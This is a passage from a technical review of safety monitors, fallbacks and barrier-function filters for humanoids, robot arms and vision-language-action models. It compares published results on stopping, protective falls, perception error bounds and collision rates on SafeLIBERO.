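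In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements. It worked well at speeds below 2 m/s and reached its limit at around 2–3 m/s. On the real G1, the team ran five movements 30 times each. The hardest movement led to 28 failures. For the second hardest, the paper reports one failure in 30 in one place and a 50% failure rate in another. The team also had not recorded the robot's pose and had to infer failures from the estimators' own outputs, so the hardware test is weak evidence.

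Neither option covers a running robot in mid-stride. Stopping then might make it fall, whereas after one more step it could stop safely. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this case.

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still try to limit the damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a network that predicts falls, giving about 0.41 s of warning, with a learned controller that lands the robot on sturdy parts and protects its head and hands. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 4,036 N when the walking controller kept running, 3,138 N with damping alone, and 1,279 N with the protective controller.

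On the real G1, the team measured peak impulse over 0.1 s instead of peak force. It was 286.1 N·s with the protective controller and 367.1 N·s with damping, a reduction of 22.1%. In simulation, the reduction was about 18%. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but Meng and colleagues note that falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

False alarms matter here because the robot responds by dropping to the floor. The predictor misclassified 0.06% of stable states, which is less reassuring than it sounds. At 50 predictions a second, that would mean a false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were evenly spread. They probably cluster around the strong disturbances in the test data, and the predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers pushed the real robot.

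The protective controller also protects only the robot. It senses only the robot's joints and orientation, so it can't steer a fall away from a person. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that learned to brace with its arms in a triangle and spread its legs. This reduces damage to the robot, but its limbs could hit someone nearby.

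*Physical AI* argues that a safety framework for humanoids should allow for falls and cover getting up and resuming the task. Robots can now do this in favourable conditions. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers kicked a humanoid while it walked or ran. It stayed on its feet in 16 of the 20 trials they could evaluate, and in the other four it fell, got up and carried on. One further kick triggered the hardware's own protection.

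Clutter makes getting up harder. In *ROOF* (2026), a G1 stood up in every attempt on open, flat ground but in only 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles. It usually failed when something could trap a limb, such as a ladder under a board. It often succeeded by pushing or tipping objects aside, which would be a poor fallback if the object were a shelf next to a child.

### When the fallback is also learned

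The induction argument for run-time assurance holds only if the fallback never fails from a recoverable state, but a learned fallback succeeds only with some probability. Sun and colleagues therefore define a state as stoppable if the fallback succeeds from it with at least a chosen probability. Each intervention still has some chance of failing, so the induction no longer guarantees safety.

The monitor's errors add to this risk. In one simulated test by Long and colleagues, 797 of 16,161 stops would have ended in failure, and the monitor wrongly approved 31 of those 797 (3.9%). On unfamiliar movements, a combination of the two estimators wrongly approved 18.5% of the failing stops.

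The monitor rejected 766 stops that would have failed, but also 1,491 that would have succeeded. If damping always ends in a fall, the robot would fall in 2,288 of the 16,161 cases with the monitor, compared with 797 if it always tried to stop. The monitor would nearly triple the number of falls, though almost all of them would be deliberate. This is worthwhile only if a deliberate fall does much less harm than a failed stop. In Meng and colleagues' simulations, damping reduced the peak force by only 22%, so the case for this monitor depends on pairing it with a better way to fall.

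Training the monitor and the fallback in the same simulator creates another problem, because a wrong assumption can affect both. When Sun and colleagues raised the simulated friction of the floor, hard stops tipped the robot over its feet more often, and the monitor recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%.

Checking the plan, as in Black-Box Simplex, removes the need to trust the fallback but still requires an accurate model, which is hard to obtain for a robot whose feet slip and strike the ground. Until someone can verify a fallback for walking, keeping people out of reach of a falling robot may be more dependable.

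### What a failed fallback does to people

A 50 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s has 56 J of kinetic energy (½*mv*²). If it is a humanoid and its centre of mass drops 0.6 m in a fall, gravity adds about 294 J, about five times as much.

The severity of an injury depends on the energy of the impact, the part of the body hit, and the shape of the surface that hits it. The robot safety specification ISO/TS 15066 therefore limits both force and pressure. For the chest, the force limit is 140 N if the robot presses someone against a fixed object and 280 N for a brief impact from which the person can move away. For the face, the limit is 65 N, with no higher allowance for brief impacts.

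The specification estimates the force of an impact by treating the body as a mass on a spring:

*F* = *v*√(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_robot + 1/*m*_body

For the chest, it uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness *k* of 25,000 N/m. A 50 kg robot that hits someone's chest at 1.5 m/s would exert about 1,120 N, four times the limit for a brief impact. It would have to slow to 0.38 m/s to meet the limit. So where contact is possible, the fallback may need to limit the robot's speed well before anyone is in its path.

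Pressure is force divided by area. A force of 140 N produces 70 N/cm² when spread over 2 cm², but 280 N/cm² through a corner of 0.5 cm². The second figure is more than twice the specification's limit of 120 N/cm² for sustained pressure on the breastbone. A robot can therefore stay within the force limit and still exceed the pressure limit if it is holding a knife or has a sharp edge.

Stopping can make a crushing injury worse. If a robot arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, locking the brakes keeps the hand pinned. It is safer for the arm to back away or let the person push it aside, provided that it doesn't drop what it is holding. The best response to contact therefore depends on what the arm has touched and what it is carrying.

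The simulated protective falls produced a force of 1,279 N, which is also far above these limits. The comparison is rough because the floor is stiffer than a chest, but a fall that leaves the robot's sensors undamaged could still badly injure a person underneath.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Software actions are often reversible. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a database can cancel a half-finished transaction. The monitor of Kekatos and colleagues goes further and tests each call on a copy of its world model first. A robot about to drop a cup has no copy of the cup to test on. It can simulate the drop, but the simulation is only as accurate as its model.

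But some robot errors are reversible, and some harm done by software is not. A robot that puts a plate on the wrong shelf can move it back. If a software agent emails a patient's record to a stranger, deleting the sent message doesn't undo the disclosure. Burns, broken glass and disclosed data all have to be prevented, because the fallback cannot reverse them.

Software agents and robots differ mainly in when harm becomes unavoidable. A software agent usually discloses data in a single call, such as sending an email, and the monitor can wait to inspect that call until just before it runs. With a robot, harm becomes unavoidable at some point during a continuous movement, often before any harm is visible, so the monitor has to act while the situation still looks harmless.

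### How severity affects timing

An early intervention leaves more room to recover but is more often unnecessary. If intervening reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

*pH* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of harm without the intervention, *H* is how bad the harm would be, and *C* is the cost of intervening. A robot carrying towels can wait until a collision is fairly likely. With boiling water, *H* is much larger, so it should slow down when the probability is still small.

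In simulation, the monitor by Sun and colleagues missed 0.6% of unsafe states at a cautious threshold but raised a false alarm in 38% of safe ones. At a permissive threshold, it missed 18.5% of unsafe states and raised a false alarm in only 1.1% of safe ones. If one state in 100 is unsafe, the cautious threshold is better only when missing an unsafe state is at least about 200 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. It is easily that much worse if the robot might fall on a child, but probably not if it might drop a towel.

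Sun and colleagues suggest that their cautious setting meets SIL 2, an industrial safety level, because it recognises over 99% of unsafe states. The simulation does not establish this, because a safety level applies to the whole protective function, including its hardware and the fallback, and the classifier is only one part of that function.

Hobbs and colleagues make the same comparison between a lift door and a fighter aircraft. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid trapping someone. A needless pull-up in a fighter aircraft interrupts the mission, so its designers can accept very few. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal safety buffer and a smaller one for low flying, which gives less protection but interrupts them less often.

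The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the fallback. A wheeled robot that brakes unnecessarily loses a little time, while a humanoid that drops to the floor may break something or hurt someone. A humanoid should therefore start with mild interventions, such as slowing down, taking shorter steps or putting down its load. It can then reserve the protective fall for the last few tenths of a second, when the alternative is an uncontrolled fall.

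## What does the monitor guarantee when the robot's sensors are wrong?

A software agent's monitor has an exact record of the agent's calls, but a robot's monitor has to use camera images, laser readings and wheel rotations to estimate where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what is in its way.

The induction argument applies to the state the monitor checks, which is estimated from sensor data, so the proof can be valid while the robot is unsafe. Suppose a person in dark clothes stands 0.5 m in front of the robot, but the detector misses them and reports a wall 4 m away as the nearest obstacle. At 1.5 m/s, the monitor lets the robot accelerate, which would be safe if the wall were the nearest obstacle, and the robot hits the person.

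### A distance known only to within *e*

A slightly wrong distance is easier to deal with than a missed person. If the sensor reads *d* and its error is at most *e*, the obstacle could be as close as *d* − *e*, so the monitor must use that value. The robot that needs 0.375 m to stop from 1.5 m/s must start braking at a reading of 0.375 m + *e*, or 0.475 m if *e* is 10 cm. The robot safety standard adds the terms *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ to its separation distance for the same reason.

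Errors in speed also matter, and their effect grows with speed because stopping distance depends on its square. If the measured speed may be wrong by *e*ᵥ, the smallest distance that could be left over after full braking is

*h*_min = (*d* − *e*) − (*v* + *e*ᵥ)²/(2*a*)

When the sensors read a distance of 1 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the safety margin is 0.625 m if both readings are exact. If the readings can be off by up to 0.1 m and 0.2 m/s, the monitor can guarantee a margin of only 0.42 m. A safety filter with *γ* = 2 would then require braking at about 1.5 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s².

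The error may also grow as the robot moves. Many robots estimate their position by adding up their own movements, a method called odometry. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) found that a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. After 5 m, the estimate could be 0.9 m short. The error could exceed a fixed allowance of 10 cm after little more than half a metre.

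### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

With a wall straight ahead, the worst case is obvious because closer is always worse. It is less obvious for a robot that can steer around obstacles. One approach is to evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state and make it stricter by a robustness term *ρ*:

d*h*/d*t* + *γh* − *ρ* ≥ 0

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a safety condition that accounts for measurement error in robots that estimate their state with learned perception. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested it on a Segway with a stereo camera in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021).

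*ρ* is hard to choose. A small term doesn't cover large errors, but *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a very large one can make the commands change sharply when the estimate barely changes. That paper proves that its own version preserves the original safe region, but only for small errors. According to Rober and colleagues, when the error is large, a measurement-robust barrier may be impossible to find even if an ordinary one exists.

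A stricter approach requires one command that satisfies the barrier condition at every state within the error bound. For example, if a pillar might be slightly left or right of the robot's path, some of the possible states require steering right and others require steering left, so the robot slows down or stops in front of a pillar it could have passed on either side.

Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that treats two parts of the barrier condition differently. The first part describes how the margin changes whatever the robot does, and the second describes the effect of the command. They take the worst case over all possible states for the first part but use the estimated state for the second, so the robot can commit to one side. Only an error in the second part can then make a command appear safer than it is. After the filter chooses a command, a further calculation checks whether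 there is enough slack to cover that error. If there is, the command satisfies the barrier condition at every state within the bound. If not, the filter offers no guarantee for that command.

They also trained a neural network to imitate the worst-case calculation and then tuned it in simulated runs to be less cautious. This version is faster but has no formal guarantee. They compared the filters on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, using 1,000 runs for each filter and error level. In their simpler two-dimensional test, the error level is the largest position error in metres.

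| Filter | Collisions, error level 0.1 | Collisions, error level 0.3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed robustness term, small | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed robustness term, large | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| One command for all possible states | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the first part only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned version | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

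No collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. The filter that looks for one command for all states was also safe, but 2–3% of its runs timed out before the drone reached its goal. It also takes 45 ms per step, which is too slow for a fast control loop.

The team then tested the learned version on the Go2, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its odometry. They shifted its position estimate sideways by 15 cm to make this harder. The robot collided in three of ten runs with an ordinary barrier and in none of ten with the learned version. If the two barriers were equally good, all three collisions would fall on the ordinary one about one time in ten, so the count alone is weak evidence. The recorded paths are stronger evidence. They show that the robot collided because it was further along, or further to one side, than its estimated position.

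In these runs, the team had set the error bound to cover both the drift and the shift. The experiment therefore tested the filter with a correct bound and gives little evidence of how the filter behaves when the bound is wrong.

The 2020 paper also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. This assumption fails when a person is hidden, because a picture of a shelf with a child behind it can be identical to a picture of the shelf with nobody there. No robustness term for the distance to the shelf will account for the child.

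### Where the error bound comes from

All these methods need a value for *e*. Engineers can sometimes derive it from known properties of the sensor, but this is hard when a neural network estimates the distance from images. In that case, they can use split conformal prediction, the method used to set the spacecraft monitor's recovery deadline.

To apply it to perception, an engineer compares the network's estimates with distances measured by a more accurate instrument and sorts the errors by size. With 199 recorded errors and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 12 cm, the monitor uses *d* − 0.12 m. Estimates usually get worse with distance, so the engineer may want separate bounds for near and far objects. Zheng and colleagues cite recent work on such state-dependent bounds and suggest specifying them in the interface between perception and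 the rest of the system.

A 5% miss rate per reading is high for a robot. At ten readings a second, the true error would exceed the bound about once every two seconds on average. One remedy is to record the largest error in each complete run and calibrate on those values, so that the 5% miss rate applies to each run as a whole. This needs many more runs and gives a larger bound.

As with the recovery deadline, the bound doesn't carry over to new conditions. If the engineer recorded the errors in daylight and the robot now drives down a dark corridor, the typical error may be 40 cm, but the monitor will still subtract 12 cm. The calculation doesn't check whether the bound is out of date. In discussing certification, Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that a change in conditions can invalidate the calibration behind a threshold even if it doesn't make the robot unsafe.

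A person the detector misses has no estimated distance, so an engineer who records errors only for detected people leaves out the most dangerous cases. The engineer could instead count each miss as an infinite error. In the example above, ten misses among the 199 records would then make the bound infinite, which correctly shows that the detector cannot support a 95% guarantee. With nine or fewer misses, the bound stays finite but does not cover the people the detector misses.

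### Checking one sensor against another

A monitor can sometimes detect a bad estimate by comparing it with an independent one. For example, a GPS receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals are all consistent with one position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this check to a landing system that uses a neural network to locate features in a camera image. The network also predicts how uncertain each location is, and the monitor uses this to determine how much disagreement is normal. The check can detect one misplaced feature, but probably not an error that shifts all the features together.

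The avionics company Collins Aerospace took the idea further by using different kinds of sensor. In its demonstration, a neural network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the same distance by conventional means:

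- **GPS:** This monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time and is the preferred one.
- **Computer vision:** Conventional edge and pattern detection finds the centre line. The system uses this monitor when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS monitor's position.
- **Inertial sensors:** This monitor adds up accelerations and takes over only when the other two are unavailable.

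The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. Over a minute, a velocity error of 0.05 m/s becomes a position error of 3 m, and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 18 m.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A second program uses the aircraft's position, and where it would come to rest if it began to stop now, to choose between normal speed, slowing and halting. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data, which helps the aircraft resume after it has slowed or stopped. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that their logic is correct, but the proofs don't cover the accuracy of the position estimates.

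To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it fails.

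Collins Aerospace ran this demonstration on Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform, in a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports tests in simulation and on a small aircraft. When something obscured the camera, the system detected the obstruction and stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. It is unclear from that account, which covers three teams' tools together, which of them detected the fault.

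The design works because afternoon light that causes errors in the network doesn't affect GPS. The conventional vision monitor is less independent of the network. If they share a camera, fog or dirt on the lens could cause errors in both.

In the same slides, Cofer raises the more basic problem of whether engineers can define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing, they apparently can. A database contains the runway's position, GPS gives the aircraft's position, and the fallback is to stop. Conventional instruments could provide the same information as the network.

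A robot that works among people usually has to rely on perception to locate them. A household robot, for example, has no database of where a toddler is. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls perception a strength of neural networks but also the hardest thing to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are difficult to write down. His team later demonstrated an aircraft avoiding another one despite a deliberately defective planning network, but the monitor didn't need perception because the other aircraft broadcast its position by radio.

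### An assured model of the world

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates two tasks for a monitor, which it calls a guard. The guard needs a model of the world that describes where things are and how they are moving, and it has to keep the machine's behaviour acceptable given that model. Conventional calculations such as stopping distances can do much of the second task, and engineers know how to assure them. The first task is harder. A guard on a self-driving car, for example, has to perceive the other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning.

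A guard that uses learned perception can still be useful if a simpler or different system guards it in turn, and so on down to one that engineers can assure by conventional means. On a delivery robot, a camera system might recognise people and predict where they will walk. A laser scanner that detects only whether something is there could guard the camera system, and a bumper that cuts power to the wheels could guard the scanner. Each layer relies less on interpreting the scene than the one above it, but acts later and more crudely.

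Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend diversity, explanations and "micro-ODDs". An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the safety claims are meant to hold, and a micro-ODD is a small subdivision of it. Evidence about a detector is easier to gather for one well-lit corridor than for every building.

The value of diversity depends on whether the detectors fail in different situations. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases, which is the sort of rate Bloomfield and Rushby mean by a rare failure. Now suppose all the misses occur in the dimmest 1% of scenes, where each detector misses one person in ten. Each still misses one person in 1,000, but both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Two cameras with different networks could easily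 behave like this. A camera and a laser scanner are less likely to, because the scanner supplies its own light.

Zheng and colleagues call the underlying problem the "neural-symbolic-physical assurance gap". They favour systems in which neural perception produces an explicit list of objects and relations, because programs can check rules against such a list. But if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the reasoning that follows may be formally correct but based on a false description of the scene. Less obvious errors can occur when a conversion step turns "probably behind the table" into "behind the table", or when a later step translates a correct decision into the wrong coordinates.

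They propose that perception should report, along with its conclusion about each object, the uncertainty, the evidence and the conditions under which the result is valid. It should also be able to return "unknown". The monitor can then restrict the robot as uncertainty rises, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

The monitor can treat the nearest point the robot cannot see as an obstacle, so the robot slows down before a blind corner. This would help with a child behind a shelf, but not with a person in plain view whom the detector has labelled with high confidence as a coat stand. Zheng and colleagues accept that testing will remain necessary where nobody can prove the link between the symbols and the physical world. They also note that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states, so no monitor can check those properties directly during operation.

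### Learning the unsafe region from images

Everything so far assumes that engineers can describe the danger once the robot knows where things are. That assumption holds for collisions but not for a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets. Whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag folds and how they slide inside it, which the camera can't see. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, argue that it would be extremely difficult to write down the failure states and the equations of motion, even with perfect information about every object.

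They propose a latent safety filter, which learns the unsafe region from images in three steps:

1. A neural network called a world model learns from recordings of the robot to compress each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and to predict how an action will change it.
2. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, such as sweets on the table.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions finds the states from which failure is unavoidable, together with a recovery policy for the others.

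The third step uses essentially the same calculation as ReGuard, the learned guardrail for software agents. Like ReGuard, the filter switches to its recovery policy when an action's predicted result scores below a threshold. The training takes place in predicted futures, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets to learn.

A simulated task shows why the third step is needed. A robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe sequence of 28 steps, the classifier detected a failure only at the end, after the blocks had fallen. The filter flagged the sequence at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%.

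For the bag of sweets, the team recorded 1,300 sequences with a real arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, a person picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and a person spilled in the other 150. The filter was then tested on a controller that had wrongly learned to lift the bag by its closed end. Spills became 63.6% less frequent but still occurred in 26.4% of runs. With 15 runs per condition, this appears to be a drop from 11 runs to 4. Spills were also smaller, with all but one under 5% of the bag, whereas the controller alone often emptied about 85%. The filter did not interfere with a second controller that already lifted the bag correctly.

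These improvements are useful, but the filter still fails in about a quarter of runs, which is far from a guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly trained filter would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They tested this with a simulated car whose world model was trained on data with no right turns. The filter classified states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right. This error was cautious, but gaps in the data could also make the filter classify a dangerous state as safe.

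The simple correction *d* − *e* is also unavailable with a learned monitor. An engineer can measure the error of a distance in centimetres and subtract it. The latent state in the bag experiment consists of 98,304 numbers without physical units, so there is no obvious way to measure its error or choose a margin that covers it. The team raised the switching threshold from 0 to 0.3 to leave some margin, but 0.3 doesn't correspond to any distance or time.

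The filter's monitor and recovery policy share a world model, much as the humanoid's monitor and fallback shared a simulator. A single misread image can therefore both delay the intervention and lead the recovery policy to choose the wrong action.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) defends the approach on the grounds that it can cover a wide range of hazards. A robot may topple one object by pushing another, make a stack unstable or put something heavy on a fragile surface, and none of these hazards can naturally be defined by a fixed distance. Without a learned monitor, the robot may realistically have no monitor for them.

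Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes the hazard as a written instruction, so users can change it without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) similarly takes a picture of the situation to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues report fewer violations but only partial success with instructions the filter had not seen in training. Their filter also processes the scene with part of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. If the robot's controller uses the same model, the filter and the controller may miss the same object.

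A robot can use both kinds of monitor if the verified one can override the other. The latent filter would reduce spills, and a collision monitor would then check every command, including the filter's recovery actions. Without that check, an arm that swings a bag upright to stop sweets from spilling could hit someone nearby.

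## How well do safety filters work on robots driven by vision-language-action models?

A vision-language-action model outputs motion commands, so an engineer can put a safety filter between the model and the motors without retraining the model. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with a filter called AEGIS and built a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, to test it. A robot arm has to complete 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with an obstacle either beside the object it needs or directly in the arm's path. The team ran each of the 32 scenes, two per task, 50 times.

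Without a filter, the VLA π0.5 hit the obstacle in 82.9% of runs. The AEGIS filter reduced this to 31.1%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle the arm knocks over can hide the object it needs.

### From a camera image to a barrier

A control barrier function needs positions and shapes, but a VLA receives only images and an instruction. AEGIS fills this gap once, at the start of each run:

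1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the image and names the one object the robot is most likely to hit, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector draws a box around that object.
3. Depth cameras turn the contents of the box into points in space. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which may be stray readings, and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the gripper.

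The barrier function *h* is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Twenty times a second, the filter finds the command closest to the VLA's that satisfies d*h*/d*t* ≥ −10*h*. When the ellipsoids are 2 cm apart, for example, they may approach each other at no more than 20 cm/s. The calculation takes about 0.36 ms.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle if their ellipsoids fully enclose them. They attribute the remaining collisions to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover and to errors in the steps before the filter, which may identify the wrong object, locate it incorrectly or trim too many points. Trimming the farthest 20% of points is a weakness in the design. If a jug's handle is among those points, it may lie outside the ellipsoid, and the proof then doesn't apply to the whole jug.

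### Guarding more than the gripper

AEGIS covers only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock a glass off the table. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the same method to five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. With everything else unchanged, the extra coverage reduced the collision rate on SafeLIBERO from 31.3% to 25.2%.

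Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter doesn't fit a shape to each obstacle. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation in the free space between them:

∇²*h* = *f*, with *f* < 0 in free space and *h* = 0 on every obstacle surface

The solution is smooth, positive in free space and zero at the obstacles, so it can serve as a barrier function for any arrangement of objects. The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm's surface. It enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between these points. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around that object too.

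Adding the extra points for the held object reduced collisions by the arm or its load from 23.3% of runs to 8.8%. With AEGIS, the collision rate was 27.0% under the same conditions.

Updating a map with 1 cm cells throughout the workspace took about 262 ms. Using 3 cm cells for most of the workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task cut this to 8.5 ms.

The robot also completed fewer tasks with the stricter filter (55.5%) than with AEGIS (68.1%). In some of the failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the VLA then tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

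### Moving obstacles, and what the filter learns from the VLA

An ellipsoid fitted at the start of a run is soon out of date if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) adds scenes to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. Its stand-in for AEGIS is a filter that receives the obstacle's true position at the start and never updates it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 70.8% of these runs with the stand-in, only slightly below the 76.3% without a filter. With the paper's own filter, it collided in 26.9%.

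That filter tracks every object in view and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the VLA is about to handle. It identifies this object using one of the VLA's attention heads, parts of the network that determine how strongly each region of the image affects the output. Park and colleagues recorded every head during four runs and chose the one whose attention fell most reliably on the correct object. The filter exempts the object that receives the most attention relative to its apparent size, unless no object has a clear lead, in which case all of them remain obstacles. Reading the head takes only 0.8 ms because the VLA has already done most of the calculation.

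The drawback is that the filter is no longer independent of the model it guards. A separate network still supplies the obstacle positions, but the VLA's attention in effect determines which object the filter ignores. If someone asks for a plastic cup and the VLA reaches for a glass vase, its attention will probably be on the vase, so the filter would ignore the vase and let the arm hit it.

One of the team's results suggests that such errors could cluster. In 80 runs, they measured how strongly the head attended to the correct object early on. A randomly chosen successful run scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. They propose using this attention score as a sign of the VLA's confidence. But the result also means that the filter's information tends to be worse in runs where the VLA is failing, which may be when the robot most needs the filter.

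Retraining the VLA could also change what the chosen head responds to. A team would then have to recheck the filter after each update, which a Simplex architecture does not require.

Other filters get this information from different sources. In their hardware tests, Wilkinson and colleagues use the task description to determine which objects the robot may touch. Agarwal and Raghunathan use a separate vision-language model to name the hazard at the start, then follow it by tracking small patches of the camera image from frame to frame. They tested this in simulation with one stationary and five moving hazards, using 624 runs for each. The collision rate was 65.6% without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with their method. Task success was about 62% in all three cases.

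Better tracking would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved furthest, the arm collided in 22.4% of runs when the filter tracked the hazard from images and in 18.4% when the filter was given the hazard's exact shape and motion.

### Single commands and action chunks

A VLA usually outputs an action chunk, which is a sequence of commands. Checking the whole chunk only before the robot starts to move is risky around people, because ten commands at 20 per second last half a second, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore check each command just before the robot carries it out, as do Agarwal and Raghunathan.

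Checking commands one at a time can spoil the rest of the chunk, because each command is typically a small movement from the arm's current position. If a chunk contains ten movements of 1 cm followed by a grasp, and the filter cancels three of the movements, the gripper closes 3 cm short of the object. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this by turning the chunk into a path. The filter runs faster than the VLA and follows the path as closely as safety allows, so the arm can catch up once the way is clear. Even then, the VLA receives no information about the correction until it produces its next chunk.

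*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraints earlier, while the model is still generating each chunk of actions. On the SafeLIBERO tasks that vary the target object, the robot collided in 16.0% of runs and completed 85.8% of tasks with this method. The paper lists 25.3% and 80.3% for AEGIS.

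But the two methods may not have had the same time limit. The AEGIS averages are identical to those Hu and colleagues published for a version of the test that limited runs to 300 steps and let the gripper move but not rotate. The runs of English and colleagues averaged 484 steps in one scene, so some of their gain in task success may come from a longer time limit.

### The results side by side

Four studies ran π0.5 on all the SafeLIBERO scenes with static obstacles. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages of the results they list for each group of tasks.

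| Study | Filter | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | None | 82.9% | 57.8% | Not reported |
| | AEGIS | 31.1% | 67.5% | Not reported |
| Park and colleagues | None | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% |
| | Stand-in for AEGIS | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| | Attention-guided | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
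| | AEGIS | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| | Whole arm and held object | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| | AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |

Only results from the same study are directly comparable. Agarwal and Raghunathan count a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, as the original benchmark code does. Park and colleagues count contact with any object other than the target. Wilkinson and colleagues discard contacts in which the visible shapes don't overlap, run the controllers five times as fast and slightly change the success criteria. AEGIS has to identify the obstacle from images in the original study and in Agarwal and Raghunathan's, whereas the other two teams tell the filter which object is the obstacle.

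The last column varies much less than the collision rates. The whole-arm filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but no more collision-free successes. Many of the runs it kept safe apparently ended with the task unfinished. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured this directly and found that, with the wider coverage and no tracking, the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

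A different approach is to train the VLA itself to avoid obstacles. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a simulated benchmark of 75 tasks, some of which require the arm to move around human hands holding objects. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and tested them without a filter. On tasks with familiar obstacles on a table, one of them, π0.5, collided in 2.7% of runs and completed 58.0% of tasks without a violation. Near hands holding unfamiliar objects, it collided in 10.0% of runs and completed 51.3% of tasks without a violation.

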